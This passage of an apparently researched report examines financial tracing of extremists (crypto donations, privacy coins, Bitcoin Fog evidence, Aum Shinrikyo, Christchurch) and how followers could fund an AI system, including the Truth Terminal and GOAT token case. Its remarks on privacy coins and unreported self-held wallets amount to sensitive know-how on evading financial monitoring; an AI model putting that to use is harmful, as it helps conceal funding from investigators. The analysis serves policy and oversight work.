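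Because SPLC began with people it already considered extremists, the study cannot show how to find unknown ones. It has no comparison group of charities, podcasters or lawful political campaigns, so it cannot show how many harmless addresses behave like those of extremists. The list is also more likely to include groups that published an address than those that shared one privately. Jofre and colleagues acknowledge that SPLC may have missed some extremists and that those outside the United States may behave differently.

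No comparable list exists for AI systems' followings, and compiling one would require evidence from outside the ledger.

### The donation of 8 December 2020

On 8 December 2020, a French computer programmer sent 28.15 bitcoin, worth about $522,000, to 22 addresses in a single transaction. According to CoinDesk (2021), the far-right livestreamer Nick Fuentes received the largest share, 13.5 bitcoin (about $250,000). The white nationalist leader Patrick Casey received 5% of the total, the anti-immigration group VDARE 3.3%, and the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer 3%. TribLive reported that the owners of several other addresses remained unidentified.

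An apparent suicide note went online the next day. In it, the donor lamented the decline of Western civilisation and promised to leave his "modest wealth" to certain causes and people. SPLC identifies him as Laurent Bachelier and says he killed himself on the day of the donation. On 16 December, Fuentes emptied the address that had received his share, withdrawing 13.73 bitcoin, then worth about 266,000 dollars.

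Chainalysis published its findings on 14 January 2021, eight days after the attack on the US Capitol. Its headline, which IELR Blog gives in full, described the recipients as "Involved In Last Week's Capitol Riot", but the company declined to link the donation directly to the violence. It said the timing "warrants suspicion" and told CoinDesk that it had informed the appropriate government agencies. CoinDesk noted that Fuentes had promoted the protests and attended the rally on the day of the attack, but that there was no evidence he had entered the Capitol.

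Much of this information was available before 6 January. The payment was on the public ledger the day the donor made it, and some of the recipients had published their addresses. All 22 addresses were outputs of the same transaction, so it was clear without clustering that a single payer had chosen them. The most Fuentes had previously received in a month was 2,707 dollars' worth of bitcoin, according to Finance Magnates' *Mobs Who Stormed the Capitol Received Bitcoin Donation from France*, and the gift to him was about 92 times as large. Software monitoring his address could have raised an alert the same day.

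The donor was traceable too. Joe.My.God., quoting Yahoo News, reported that the money came from a bitcoin account linked to a French exchange, which the French authorities could have asked for the customer's name. Chainalysis also found evidence that, as quoted in Newshub's *Large bitcoin payment sent to far right activists before Capitol riot* (2021), "strongly suggests" the donor was a programmer in France who had since died. An agency that investigated the alert promptly might have learned most of this by Christmas.

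The donation would not have been a warning of the attack. Donald Trump first called his supporters to Washington for 6 January in a tweet on 19 December, 11 days after the donation, so the donor cannot have been paying for that rally. The recipients might have spent some of the money on it, but the ledger does not show what Fuentes bought after he withdrew his share. Lawfare attributes the financing of the attack mainly to individual donors, crowdfunding and participants who covered their own expenses.

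An analyst who understood the whole transaction in December would have known that a dying sympathiser had made Fuentes, a far-right livestreamer, much richer. That might have justified closer attention to Fuentes's public statements, which were better evidence of what his audience might do. Federal agencies investigated the donation after the attack, but no public evidence appears to have tied it to the violence.

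### Symbolic amounts and shared donors

Some donors reveal their ideology in the amounts they send. Neo-Nazis use the number 1488 as a code, in which 14 refers to a 14-word white supremacist slogan and 88 to "Heil Hitler", H being the eighth letter of the alphabet. In 2021 Elliptic found that far-right supporters were sending amounts containing this number, such as 0.001488 bitcoin, then worth about 50 dollars. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin adoption among far-right extremists leaves its mark on the blockchain* reports that these amounts were about 30,000 times as common in far-right wallets as in the average wallet. One extremist received 47% of his payments in amounts containing the number.

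Elliptic then searched the ledger for the same pattern and found about 100 new wallets that it could link to far-right activity. This is one of the few cases in which payment data led analysts to people they did not already know about. But the reported figures omit the total number of wallets the search flagged, so readers cannot work out how often it was wrong. The search worked because the donors wanted to be recognised and the code was already familiar.

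An AI system's followers might adopt their own symbolic donation amount, perhaps taken from a version number or the system's release date. An analyst would have to know the community well to notice it, and it would indicate enthusiasm rather than intent to harm.

Chainalysis, which has used the ledger to follow broader changes in giving, estimates in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) that extremist groups in North America have received just over 20 million dollars in cryptocurrency. That is less than half of Jofre and colleagues' figure, even though the Chainalysis estimate covers a longer period and their study was confined to the far right in one country. The two used different lists and counting methods, and the size of the gap is a good reason not to rely heavily on either total.

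Europe's share of the money was close to zero before 2017 but reached nearly half between 2022 and 2024. Average donations to several types of European groups rose around the 2024 elections in France and the United Kingdom. GNET also reports that the average deposit to European white supremacists and nationalists rose by almost 270% between 2023 and 2024.

These findings do not necessarily mean that European extremism is growing quickly. Chainalysis also found that contributions had declined overall, so Europe's share could have risen partly because Americans gave less. Averages are also unreliable when there are few donors. In 2022, one person's donation of 8 million dollars to InfoWars, an American conspiracy-theory platform, distorted the worldwide average for the year. Chainalysis has a commercial interest in showing that extremist money is a serious problem and that its software can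 track it, though it acknowledges that the sums are relatively small.

The company also found that individual donors often support several causes, and that white nationalist organisations give money to one another and to groups that promote Islamophobia or Holocaust denial. According to GNET, analysts map these links by drawing donors on one side of a chart and causes on the other. They then connect any two causes that share a donor, giving more weight to pairs that share many.

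The same technique could show whether the people paying for an AI system's server were also funding something more alarming. But a single shared donor is very weak evidence of a connection between recipients. The French programmer's one transaction would link his 22 recipients in 231 pairs, even if most of them had never spoken to each other.

### Privacy coins and self-held wallets

The methods described so far depend on a ledger that outsiders can read. Monero, the best-known privacy coin, conceals the sender, the recipient and the amount. Jofre and colleagues had to leave out all 36 Monero addresses on SPLC's list because they could extract no transactions. These were about 6% of the addresses, but their share of the money could have been much larger or smaller.

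Chainalysis reports that Daily Stormer now raises money in Monero, a privacy coin. Chainalysis excludes privacy coins from its totals, so some of the decline it reports may reflect a move to payments it cannot see. Other groups have stopped publishing their addresses and share them only with supporters, which leaves analysts without an address to start tracing from.

GNET considers privacy coins harder to use and more volatile than bitcoin, which has discouraged many donors. Recipients also usually want to convert donations into ordinary money eventually, and an exchange that does this has a record of the customer. Investigators can still use public fundraising appeals, informants and seized devices.

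The owner of a self-held wallet keeps the private keys, so no company has checked the owner's identity or can freeze the money. If the wallet holds bitcoin, its payments are still visible on the ledger, so analysts can follow the money without knowing who the owner is. With Monero, an exchange may know exactly who the buyer is but be unable to see what happens to the coins afterwards.

Jofre and colleagues found that 58% of the far-right addresses belonged to self-held wallets and described this as a critical regulatory gap. They propose compulsory reporting of transfers above a threshold, and rules requiring wallet providers to build in tools that flag payments linked to extremists. Both would be difficult to enforce because a self-held wallet may be only software, with no company handling the payment that could file a report. Many law-abiding people also prefer to hold their own keys, so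 without a figure for ordinary users, the 58% does not show that extremists favour these wallets more than other people do.

Exchanges are a more practical place to look. They made up nearly 41% of the 183,218 people and services that dealt with the far-right addresses. But Chainalysis notes that when no government has designated a group, it is often unclear whether exchanges must block its transactions or file suspicious activity reports. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) found that none of the exchanges it examined had a counter-extremism policy in December 2023. Of those exchanges, Kraken had processed the most extremist money, just under $80,000.

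### How much cryptocurrency Hamas received

Analysts who have the right addresses can still badly overestimate a group's income by counting money the group did not receive. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Hamas had received about 41 million dollars in cryptocurrency in roughly two years, and that Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group, had received as much as 93 million. Two tracing companies, BitOK and Elliptic, produced the estimates by analysing addresses in Israeli seizure orders. More than 100 members of Congress cited the sums in a letter calling for action against cryptocurrency.

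Chainalysis responded within days that some estimates counted all the money passing through service providers, such as money changers, as if it belonged to the militants. In its example, a suspected provider had received about $82 million, but only about $450,000 of that involved a wallet with known terrorist connections. Elliptic also objected to how others had used its research. It said there was no evidence that Hamas had raised significant sums through cryptocurrency donations, and that one prominent appeal after the attack had collected only about $21,000. The newspaper later corrected its article.

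An analyst could reasonably treat the larger figures as an upper limit. Israel listed the addresses because it believed the groups owned or used them, and a money changer that knowingly serves militants may handle more of their money than outsiders can identify. The narrow count is therefore a minimum. But the difference between 450,000 and 82 million is too wide for an analyst to report only the larger number.

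The same mistake could affect a lawful following. If the server's organiser sent his 20,000 dollars through a small payment service that handled 2 million dollars for all its customers, an analyst who mistook the service's address for the organiser's would overstate the campaign's funds a hundredfold. A modest collection for a server might then look like the income of a well-funded organisation.

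### Tracing evidence in court and its error rate

The most important legal challenge to blockchain analysis arose from the case of Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service that pooled customers' bitcoin and paid out different coins to make the money harder to trace. L33tz and Baydakova report that, according to the US government, close to $336 million in bitcoin passed through it, including $78 million related to illegal online markets. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national, of running the service, but he said he had only been a customer.

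The case against Sterlingov relied partly on Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, a judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough to present to a jury. The judge may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it and how often it is wrong. Sterlingov's lawyers argued that Reactor was a proprietary black box with no established error rate. A Chainalysis witness acknowledged that the company had not kept a central record of Reactor's false positives and false negatives.

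Chainalysis replied that it clusters addresses cautiously, so its software is more likely to leave out an address than to add a wrong one. Prosecutors also relied on investigators' experience that records subpoenaed from exchanges matched the software's results. The trial court admitted the evidence on 29 February 2024, in an order that Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) discusses. The jury found Sterlingov guilty soon afterwards, and he received a sentence of 12 and a half years.

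The federal appeals court in Washington upheld Sterlingov's conviction on 25 September 2026. According to *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* (Keely, 2026), the court found that the government had introduced sufficiently reliable forensic evidence to link him to Bitcoin Fog. The decision will make it harder for defendants to exclude this kind of evidence, but it does not establish an error rate for such evidence, and appeals courts generally defer to trial judges on what experts may say.

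An investigator needs much less to begin a case. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test* explains that a search warrant requires only probable cause, a different standard from the one for expert testimony at trial. An exchange that closes an account because of a software label may not have to satisfy a court. So the people most likely to be harmed by a tracing error before any crime occurs would also have the fewest chances to challenge it.

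Better evidence on accuracy appeared in August 2025, between the trial and the appeal decision. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's attributions with records from three illegal services that police had seized: the mixer BestMixer and the online markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. These records show which addresses the services actually used.

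The results largely support Chainalysis's claim to be cautious, since fewer than 0.5% of its attributions were false positives. But its coverage ranged from 24.54% for one service to 94.85% for another. Coverage also changed over time and depended heavily on whether Chainalysis had identified key addresses. After adding a second tracing company, Lubbertsen and colleagues found the results difficult to generalise.

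Independent checks of this kind are rare because they need reliable records of who owned each address. For that reason, *No Country for Old Privacy* gives no error rates for its own detection rules. According to *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), only a few studies have tried to correct the traditional clustering rules. Its method uses machine learning to find clusters where the rules may have mistakenly combined two owners' addresses.

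The low false-positive rate is reassuring for cases against large criminal services, but it may not hold for political donors. Police and tracing companies had studied the three seized services closely and had many transactions from each to learn from. A new following with one address and a few hundred small gifts would provide far less data. Even a rate of 0.5% would mean up to 50 wrong addresses in a set of 10,000. If an exchange closed a follower's account because of such an error, the follower would probably never see the label that caused it.

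## What the money showed before past groups acted

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the closest precedent for a following that pools money to build something large. It had assets of roughly a billion dollars when its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Attacks that one person plans and pays for alone are much more common. In a typical case, a man living on the last of an inheritance murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019. For both attacks, the useful questions are how much money there was, who could see it, who did see it, and what anyone did about it before the violence.

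### How Aum became rich

Aum grew out of a yoga school that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in 1984. The Tokyo government recognised it as a religion in August 1989. Staff investigators for the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put its net worth at that point at less than 430 million yen, or about 4.3 million dollars (*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1995). By the time of the subway attack, less than six years later, it had more than 100 billion yen, over two hundred times as much.

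Neither figure is exact. The later one is a Japanese government estimate, and the earlier one looks low. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) report in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, that Aum spent about 7 million dollars on a disastrous campaign for the parliamentary election of February 1990. That is more than its recorded net worth six months earlier, so either money was arriving very quickly or the official figure was too low.

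Much of the wealth came from followers who joined full-time as monks and nuns. They had to cut ties with family and friends and give Aum everything they owned, which might be a telephone card worth a few dollars or a Tokyo house worth millions. Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed Aum members in prison, count three such followers at the end of 1986 and 390 at the end of 1989. Many were minors, and some had taken their families' property without permission.

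Aum also charged followers 10,000 dollars a month for a headset that supposedly matched their brain waves to Asahara's, and sold small bottles of his bathwater for 20 dollars each. The group ran computer shops, noodle restaurants, a fitness club and a babysitting firm in Japan, and a tea plantation in Sri Lanka. According to the Senate subcommittee's staff, one community apparently paid Aum 9.2 million dollars to leave, and Japanese government sources concluded that Aum made and sold illegal drugs.

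Most of the members who gave Aum their savings apparently knew nothing about its weapons plans, so their banks could not have discovered those plans. The Senate staff believed that only an inner circle understood what Aum was doing, and Danzig and colleagues found that senior figures did most of the weapons work themselves.

### Where the money went

Aum's largest known payments were for computers. In July 1995 Japanese newspapers, citing the police, reported that Aum had paid more than $400 million to foreign companies over three years. About $300 million went from its computer business to a supplier in Taiwan, and nearly $100 million went to other computer companies in the United States and elsewhere. Its other foreign spending was small by comparison. The Senate subcommittee's staff found that a contract for airtime on a state radio station in Russia, where Aum recruited heavily, cost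 $800,000 a year.

These sums probably reflect Aum's shops more than its weapons. A retailer that imports parts, sells computers and orders more parts can send the same money abroad several times a year. An analyst would have had to pick out much smaller purchases, which Aum often made through companies it controlled. In 1990 it bought rural land through a dummy company, and from 1993 one of its own firms bought industrial materials. The buyer might have looked to the seller like any other business customer.

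An AI system's followers who ran a computer business would create the same difficulty, even if they weren't trying to hide anything, because hardware they bought for their own use would be mixed up with hardware they bought to sell.

### Who could see Aum's money

Aum's banks could see a good deal of its financial activity, but Japanese law gave them little reason to report it. Japan had required banks to report suspicious transactions since 1992, but only when they suspected that the money came from drug crimes. It extended the duty to other serious crimes in 2000 and to terrorist financing in 2002. A bank that knew about Aum's drug sales would have had to report the proceeds, but the rule didn't cover donated houses or imported computers.

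Once Tokyo had recognised Aum, the Religious Corporation Law prevented the authorities from investigating its religious activities or doctrine. They interpreted this to cover almost everything a religion did, including running businesses for profit. Police could still investigate crimes in theory, but Japanese officials and experts on cults told the Senate staff that this was difficult if not impossible in practice.

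Japan adopted the law after the Second World War, under strong American influence, to protect religious groups, which the imperial government had persecuted. Roughly 200,000 groups had registered under it by 1995, and the great majority were law-abiding. But the law left no official clearly responsible for asking how a group's wealth had grown, even if it had grown two hundredfold.

Suppliers had a narrower but sometimes better view, because they knew what the buyer wanted. Some American companies that Aum or its front companies approached became suspicious about how it would use their products, and some of those sales fell through. The Senate subcommittee's staff concluded that others did not ask the right questions or did not care. No US law enforcement or intelligence agency considered Aum dangerous before the subway attack, and one counterterrorism officer told the staff that nobody had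 been paying attention to the group.

### What people did before the subway attack

Relatives noticed first. In 1989 the Tokyo government turned down Aum's application for religious status because of parents' complaints, but it relented after Aum's members picketed officials and threatened to sue. That October a weekly magazine began a seven-part series on the group, which drew hundreds of calls from affected families.

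Some of the families hired a lawyer, Tsutsumi Sakamoto. Aum charged followers thousands of dollars to drink Asahara's blood and claimed that Kyoto University had tested it, but Sakamoto discovered that the university never had. This was evidence of fraud, and it might have given the authorities grounds to investigate Aum's finances that did not depend on its beliefs. In November 1989 Aum members murdered Sakamoto, his wife and their one-year-old son.

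Early that same year, Aum had already killed a member who wanted to leave, and it had at most a few million dollars at the time. Nearly all of its fortune came after that, too late to warn anyone of the first murders. But the authorities then had several years in which the money could have led them to notice the group before it attacked the public with sarin, first in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and then in Tokyo.

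They made little use of those years. In March 1994 Aum members drugged and abducted an inn manager whose daughter belonged to the group, to get his property. His family begged the police for help, but a full investigation began only after the subway attack. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) quotes the think tank study's description of the police pursuit as "remarkably lax". Yet Danzig and colleagues also found that even occasional investigations, or the mere expectation of one, seriously disrupted the weapons programme. A modest inquiry into the group's money might therefore have been worthwhile even if it had proved nothing.

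The police eventually planned a raid on Aum after another crime committed for money. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Aum members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, an estate agent whose sister was a follower, on 28 February 1995 to extract money from him, and he died soon afterwards. Sympathisers in the armed forces warned Aum of the coming raid. The Senate staff concluded that this warning prompted the subway attack, which killed 13 people. The police raided Aum two days after the attack.

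Japan took its strongest financial measure after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks. *The Dissolution of Aum Shinri Kyô as a Religious Corporation* recounts that the courts revoked the group's religious status and ordered the liquidation of its assets. They acted because the group had built a sarin plant, which was much easier to argue than a case based on its accounts would have been in 1990. Danzig and colleagues warn that a weapons programme like Aum's is hard to assess even in retrospect and would have been far harder to assess at the time.

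### Christchurch, 2019

The Christchurch gunman did not need to raise money. The Independent reports that he inherited 457,000 Australian dollars from his father, who died in 2010, and that he lived on it except for a period when he worked as a personal trainer. By February 2018, six months after he moved to New Zealand, he had 57,395 left. The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the attack published his budget from that month, which police had recovered from his drone's memory card. In it he set aside 7,500 for travel and spread the rest over 550 days, at about 90 dollars a day.

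Rent and food made up about two thirds of the monthly spending he listed, and most of the rest went on fuel, power, a phone and a gym. The only item connected with violence was ammunition, which other members of his rifle club would also have bought. The date the money would run out, August 2019, was significant because he planned to attack then. His bank could see the balance falling but had no way of knowing about that date.

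Money also affected his timing. The Commission found that he dropped the August plan partly because he was running short of money by early 2019. He considered asking his sister for a loan, but instead asked her for more frequent payments of his share of the rent from a property they owned together. In January and February he sold at least seven belongings through Facebook. Suddenly selling possessions is one of the two financial warning signs in the American counterterrorism booklet that GAO examined, but people who are short of money often do this.

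His donations were more informative. Newshub's *Christchurch mosque attack* (2020) reports that he made at least 14, worth more than 6,000 dollars in total, to far-right groups and individuals. That would have covered roughly two months of his living expenses in New Zealand. An analyst who put the payments together would have learned that he had far-right sympathies, but the same was true of every other regular donor to those groups, and almost none of them went on to kill anyone.

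No public agency in New Zealand made the connection. *Information Sheet 1* (2021), from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), reports the Commission's finding that the only information agencies had that could or should have alerted them was an email from the gunman. He sent it to the parliamentary administration just after 1.32 pm on the day, minutes before he began shooting. The finding has critics. In *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?*, Rogers (2026) discusses a new book by Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski and sees an embarrassing gap between what they discovered with few resources and what the Commission disclosed.

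The gunman's card records were much more useful once the police had his name. He claimed that a secret order of Knights Templar had blessed his attack, and he had travelled to Poland in December 2018 to make the story believable. The Commission used the times and places of his card payments to work out that he could have spent at most an hour and 21 minutes in the city where a group with a similar name was meeting. This helped it conclude that he had invented the blessing.

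### Buffalo, 2022

On 14 May 2022 an 18-year-old who admired the Christchurch gunman murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He also acted alone, and he bought his rifle legally from a shop. Public accounts of the case describe no donors, fundraising appeal or collecting account. Nobody has said publicly that a bank reported him beforehand, but such reports are confidential, so this is only weak evidence that none did.

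The better warnings about the gunman who attacked a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 had little to do with money. He made a threatening remark at school in 2021, after which police sent him for a psychiatric evaluation, and he kept a long private diary of his plans on Discord, a chat platform. The Christchurch gunman influenced him through a manifesto and a video that were both available for free, so investigators would have found no payments connecting the two men.

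### FATF's studies of 2021 and 2025

Between these two attacks, FATF published its first study of far-right and racist terrorism, *Ethnically or Racially Motivated Terrorism Financing* (2021). The study drew on 31 questionnaire responses and 37 case studies, mostly from governments, and on a meeting of experts in November 2020. It found that people acting alone, with their own money, carried out the vast majority of attacks. Groups raised money in many more ways, but most of it appeared to come from lawful sources.

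Far-right groups also seemed less concerned with hiding their transactions than other terrorist financiers, though FATF noted that they tend to become more secretive after a government lists them or a payment company drops them. AUSTRAC found 104 channels on the video site BitChute raising money for far-right and other extremist causes. Thirty-one of them used the site's own tipping function.

The money that is easiest to trace belongs to organised groups, while most attackers spend their own. A financial intelligence unit could therefore build a detailed picture of the far-right scene in its country and still have no information about the next attacker.

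In its July 2025 update, which covers terrorism of every ideology, FATF reached much the same conclusion about individuals and small cells. They usually need little money and get it from wages, welfare payments, relatives or petty crime. The update gives more attention to newer sources, such as fundraising through social media and video games. The companies that run these platforms have records of the payments, but each payment can be tiny, and an attacker with a job doesn't need to raise money this way.

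### Why a costly plan leaves more evidence

The September 11 plot cost far more than the two shootings and far less than Aum's programme, so it belongs in the comparison too.

| Case | Money involved | Who could see it | Who noticed before the attack | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | About 4.3 million dollars in 1989, and about a billion by 1995 | Banks, suppliers, relatives, the companies that traded with it | Relatives, journalists, a lawyer and a few suppliers | Tokyo delayed its recognition, some suppliers did not sell, and the police planned a raid that leaked |
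| September 11, 2001 | 400,000 to 500,000 dollars | The hijackers' banks | No bank found the accounts suspicious | Nothing on the basis of the money |
| Christchurch, 2019 | An inheritance, down to 57,395 Australian dollars 13 months earlier | His bank, his sister and the groups he gave to | No public agency, according to the Royal Commission | Nothing |
| Buffalo, 2022 | His own money, as far as is publicly known | His bank and the shops he used | No known financial warning | Nothing on the basis of the money, though the police had acted on a threat at school |

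A plan that costs more than a few people can earn has to involve others, and any of them may complain, leave or talk. It also needs premises, where neighbours may notice activity, and equipment, whose sellers may ask what it is for. An attacker who already owns a car and a rifle can avoid nearly all of these risks of detection.

Slow preparation gives outsiders more chances to notice a group, but the extra time helps less if the same obstacle discourages them throughout. Suppose that each month there is an independent 2% chance of an official taking a serious look at a group. A three-month plan would then have about a 6% chance of attracting one, and a six-year plan would have a 77% chance. Aum's religious status discouraged officials throughout its preparations, so the extra years increased the chance of scrutiny by much less than in this example.

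The source of the money seems to matter at least as much as the amount. The September 11 hijackers got their money from al-Qaeda, and their banks noticed nothing unusual. Aum took its money from thousands of households, and many of the relatives were furious. The Canadian truckers' convoy caught GoFundMe's attention within a day because it asked the public for money. Pooling money from many people therefore makes a group easy to notice, while a single rich backer could pay for a large project and attract far less attention.

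An AI system's followers could resemble either Aum or the lone attackers, depending on what they wanted. Followers who hoped to build a large computing centre would need a lot of money, land and equipment, and would probably leave years of records. A follower who attacked a rival laboratory's staff might spend less than the Christchurch gunman donated. Both kinds of follower could belong to the same movement, and an investigator examining the computing centre's accounts would learn nothing about the attacker.

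### What these cases leave out

All four cases are well known because many people died. They can show what records an attack leaves behind, but not what share of warnings based on such records would have pointed to harmless groups. Monasteries also ask newcomers to give up their property, and many religions own shops and buy land in remote places. Nobody has counted how many of Japan's 200,000 registered religious groups looked like Aum in 1990 and never hurt anyone, so if the police had searched every group that resembled Aum, it might have been one dangerous group among ten or among a thousand.

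The choice of cases also leaves out any group that gave up because a supplier refused to sell to it or its money ran out. Such a group would not have become famous, and its leaders would have had good reason to keep quiet. Financial warnings could therefore be more useful than these four attacks suggest. To find out, researchers would have to choose groups by how they raised money early on, without knowing which turned violent, and then follow them all for years. Neither the Senate staff nor Danzig and colleagues set out to do this, and FATF's case studies began with people whom governments already considered extremists.

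## How followers' money could reach an AI system

An AI system cannot own money under current law, so a gift intended for one always belongs to a person or an organisation. Legislatures could change this, as they did when they let companies own property. For now, an AI system's followers have to give to an intermediary, as Aum's followers did when they handed their houses to a religious corporation. The intermediary they choose affects which firms hold records and whom investigators can question.

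### Five routes and their legal owners

| Route | Usual legal owner | Who holds records |
|---|---|---|
| A custodian's bank account | The custodian | His bank, the payment processor and any crowdfunding platform |
| A company or foundation | The company or foundation | Its bank, its accountants, the public registry and the tax authority |
| A cryptocurrency wallet that software can operate | Normally the person or company that set it up | Exchanges, any firm that supplies the wallet, and the company that hosts the software |
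| A token whose price followers raise | Each holder owns their own tokens, and the custodian owns those sent to the AI system | Exchanges and other trading sites |
| Computing that followers pay for themselves | Each follower is the customer; a cloud provider still owns rented machines | Card companies, cloud providers and hardware sellers |

The simplest arrangement is for a custodian to hold the money in his own account. Donors may have a legal claim against him if he breaks a promise about how he will spend it, but his bank can't know he made one. His creditors might also be able to reach the money if he went bankrupt. A company or foundation reduces that risk by owning the assets itself. Its founding documents may state that it exists to support the AI system, but its directors still sign the contracts and approve the payments.

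Software can operate a cryptocurrency wallet because sending money requires only the private key. A program that has the key can pay a supplier without anyone approving the payment. But whoever installed the program usually keeps a copy of the key and can switch the program off. If that person destroyed every other copy of the key, the program would have sole technical control of the money, though it would still run on a computer that somebody owned or rented.

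Wallets for software are also becoming an ordinary product. In August 2026, Fortune reported that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had launched an identity tool and wallet for AI shopping. A bank or exchange that treated every purchase by software as suspicious would soon be reporting routine purchases such as groceries.

The token route is the easiest to misread because a wallet can gain value without receiving any of the followers' money. Suppose a token's creator sends 10,000 tokens to an AI system's wallet. If followers' buying raises the price from one cent to one dollar, the wallet's holding rises from $100 to $10,000 on paper. But the followers' money went to the traders who sold them their tokens. The wallet's custodian receives money only by selling the tokens, and a large sale may push the price back down.

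Followers who pay for computing themselves may never create an account to collect money. If 500 people each rent 40 dollars' worth of computing, they spend 20,000 dollars a month in total, but this appears as 500 small monthly bills. It becomes resource pooling only when they put the machines under common control, for example by giving one organiser their passwords, a step that does not appear in payment records.

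### Truth Terminal and its first 50,000 dollars

The best-known AI system to receive money from admirers is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist in New Zealand, launched it in June 2024. He built it by further training Llama, Meta's freely available language model, on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude. Its posts mixed crude jokes with a mock religion based on Goatse, a shock image from the early internet.

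According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an Argentine account of the affair, the bot also posted a list of requests that included money to write a book, a "laboratory of existential hope" in a forest, and its own servers. The server campaign would make roughly the same appeal, except that here the AI system wrote it.

Marc Andreessen, a billionaire venture capitalist who followed the account, offered the bot $50,000 in bitcoin with no conditions. When he asked where to send it, the bot made up a bitcoin address. Money sent there would have been lost, so Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post, according to MDZ. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Ayrey confirmed the money had arrived, and that an employee of Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, offered to help the bot set up a secure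 wallet.

Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates the transfer to 9 July 2024 and argues that Andreessen knew he was really giving the money to Ayrey, who could change the bot's code or shut it down at any moment. The article contends that both men were playing along with a good story. Protos does not quote Andreessen as saying so, but its point about control is sound, since the bot could not have received the grant without Ayrey's intervention.

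According to MDZ, the bot's first purchase was access to an image-generation service, for which it paid Ayrey $1,000. Someone who saw only the payment might suspect a custodian of taking his followers' donations, but it could equally have been reimbursement for a subscription he had bought for the bot.

### The GOAT token

In October 2024 an anonymous user created a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency token with no business behind it, and its price depends almost entirely on attention. The user sent some of the tokens to the bot's wallet, according to the Vietnamese news site Index.vn, and another X user then encouraged the bot to talk about them. The bot did so, traders bought GOAT, and the price soared.

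In a simpler version of the story that went viral, Andreessen had funded an AI system that created a valuable currency. Ayrey said neither he nor the bot had created GOAT. Andreessen said he had no role in it and owned none.

The coverage gives figures for both GOAT's total market value and the bot's own holdings, which are very different measures. The market value passed 150 million dollars within days, and Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* later put it at 800 million. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, so it covers everyone's holdings and assumes that all of them could sell at that price. The newsletter amistrongeryet reported that the bot's wallet held about 300,000 dollars' worth of GOAT when the market value was 150 million, which is about 0.2% of the total.

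More donations followed, mostly of other memecoins. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news aggregator, reported in early 2025 that the bot's treasury contained more than 500 kinds of token and was worth 43 million dollars on paper. By then GOAT was no longer the largest holding, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*. CryptoRank added that there were too few buyers for anyone to readily sell the tokens without essentially killing the projects behind them.

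MDZ claims that the AI system earned 66 million dollars and cannot spend any of it, which seems inconsistent with its own account of the 1,000-dollar payment. Andreessen's 50,000 dollars in bitcoin is the only well-documented gift of money that Ayrey could have spent immediately. Sales of donated tokens raised more, but the treasury's paper value is not a reliable measure of how much.

### Who was giving, and why

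Most of the people who sent tokens to Truth Terminal were probably speculating. The Daily Dot, an internet news site, attributes the wallet's money to memecoin traders, and Index.vn says that supporters sent tokens in the hope of promotion. A trader who owns 10,000 dollars' worth of a new token might send a tenth of it to the bot. If the bot then mentions the token and the price doubles, the trader's remaining share is worth 18,000 dollars. The trader was really paying for advertising, although the transfer looks on the ledger like a gift of 1,000 dollars to an AI system.

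A believer would be more likely to send bitcoin or dollars, because the bot's posts can't affect their price much. An analyst could use this difference as a rough test, and also check whether the sender of a new token held a lot more of it. Neither check is reliable, because traders can spread their tokens across several wallets and some believers also hope to get rich. Andreessen, who sent bitcoin, seems to have been neither a trader nor a believer, and MDZ says he followed the account for fun.

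People who trade a token because its price is moving are not a following in the sense used here, even if they repeat the jokes. Some of Truth Terminal's admirers may have been sincere, but the price of GOAT doesn't measure how many, because the token could have lost nearly all its value without any of them losing faith, and a small group could have stayed devoted to the bot without buying the token.

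### Ayrey's part in the bot's posts and money

Ayrey had a say in what the bot published. In Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, he explained that he selected "branches", meaning that he chose which of the language model's many possible continuations of a text to develop. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that he had also said the bot wrote all of its posts itself.

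Both statements can be true, because choosing among drafts is different from writing them. But the choice can matter more than the writing. If a model produced nine requests for money to buy a yacht and one for money to buy a server, a custodian who published only the server request would give followers the impression that the AI system was determined to obtain computing power.

The bot also influenced Ayrey, its custodian, who told Agnew that its humour had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf. He said he was unsure whether the agent was in the model, in its ideas or in the bot he was helping to steer. Since Ayrey himself could not say who was in charge, an investigator is unlikely to be able to tell from his bank statements.

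Some of the bot's supposed achievements were human work. Protos reported that Ayrey had credited the bot with creating a website for GOAT and helping to register the domain name, when it had done neither.

### Custody since 2024

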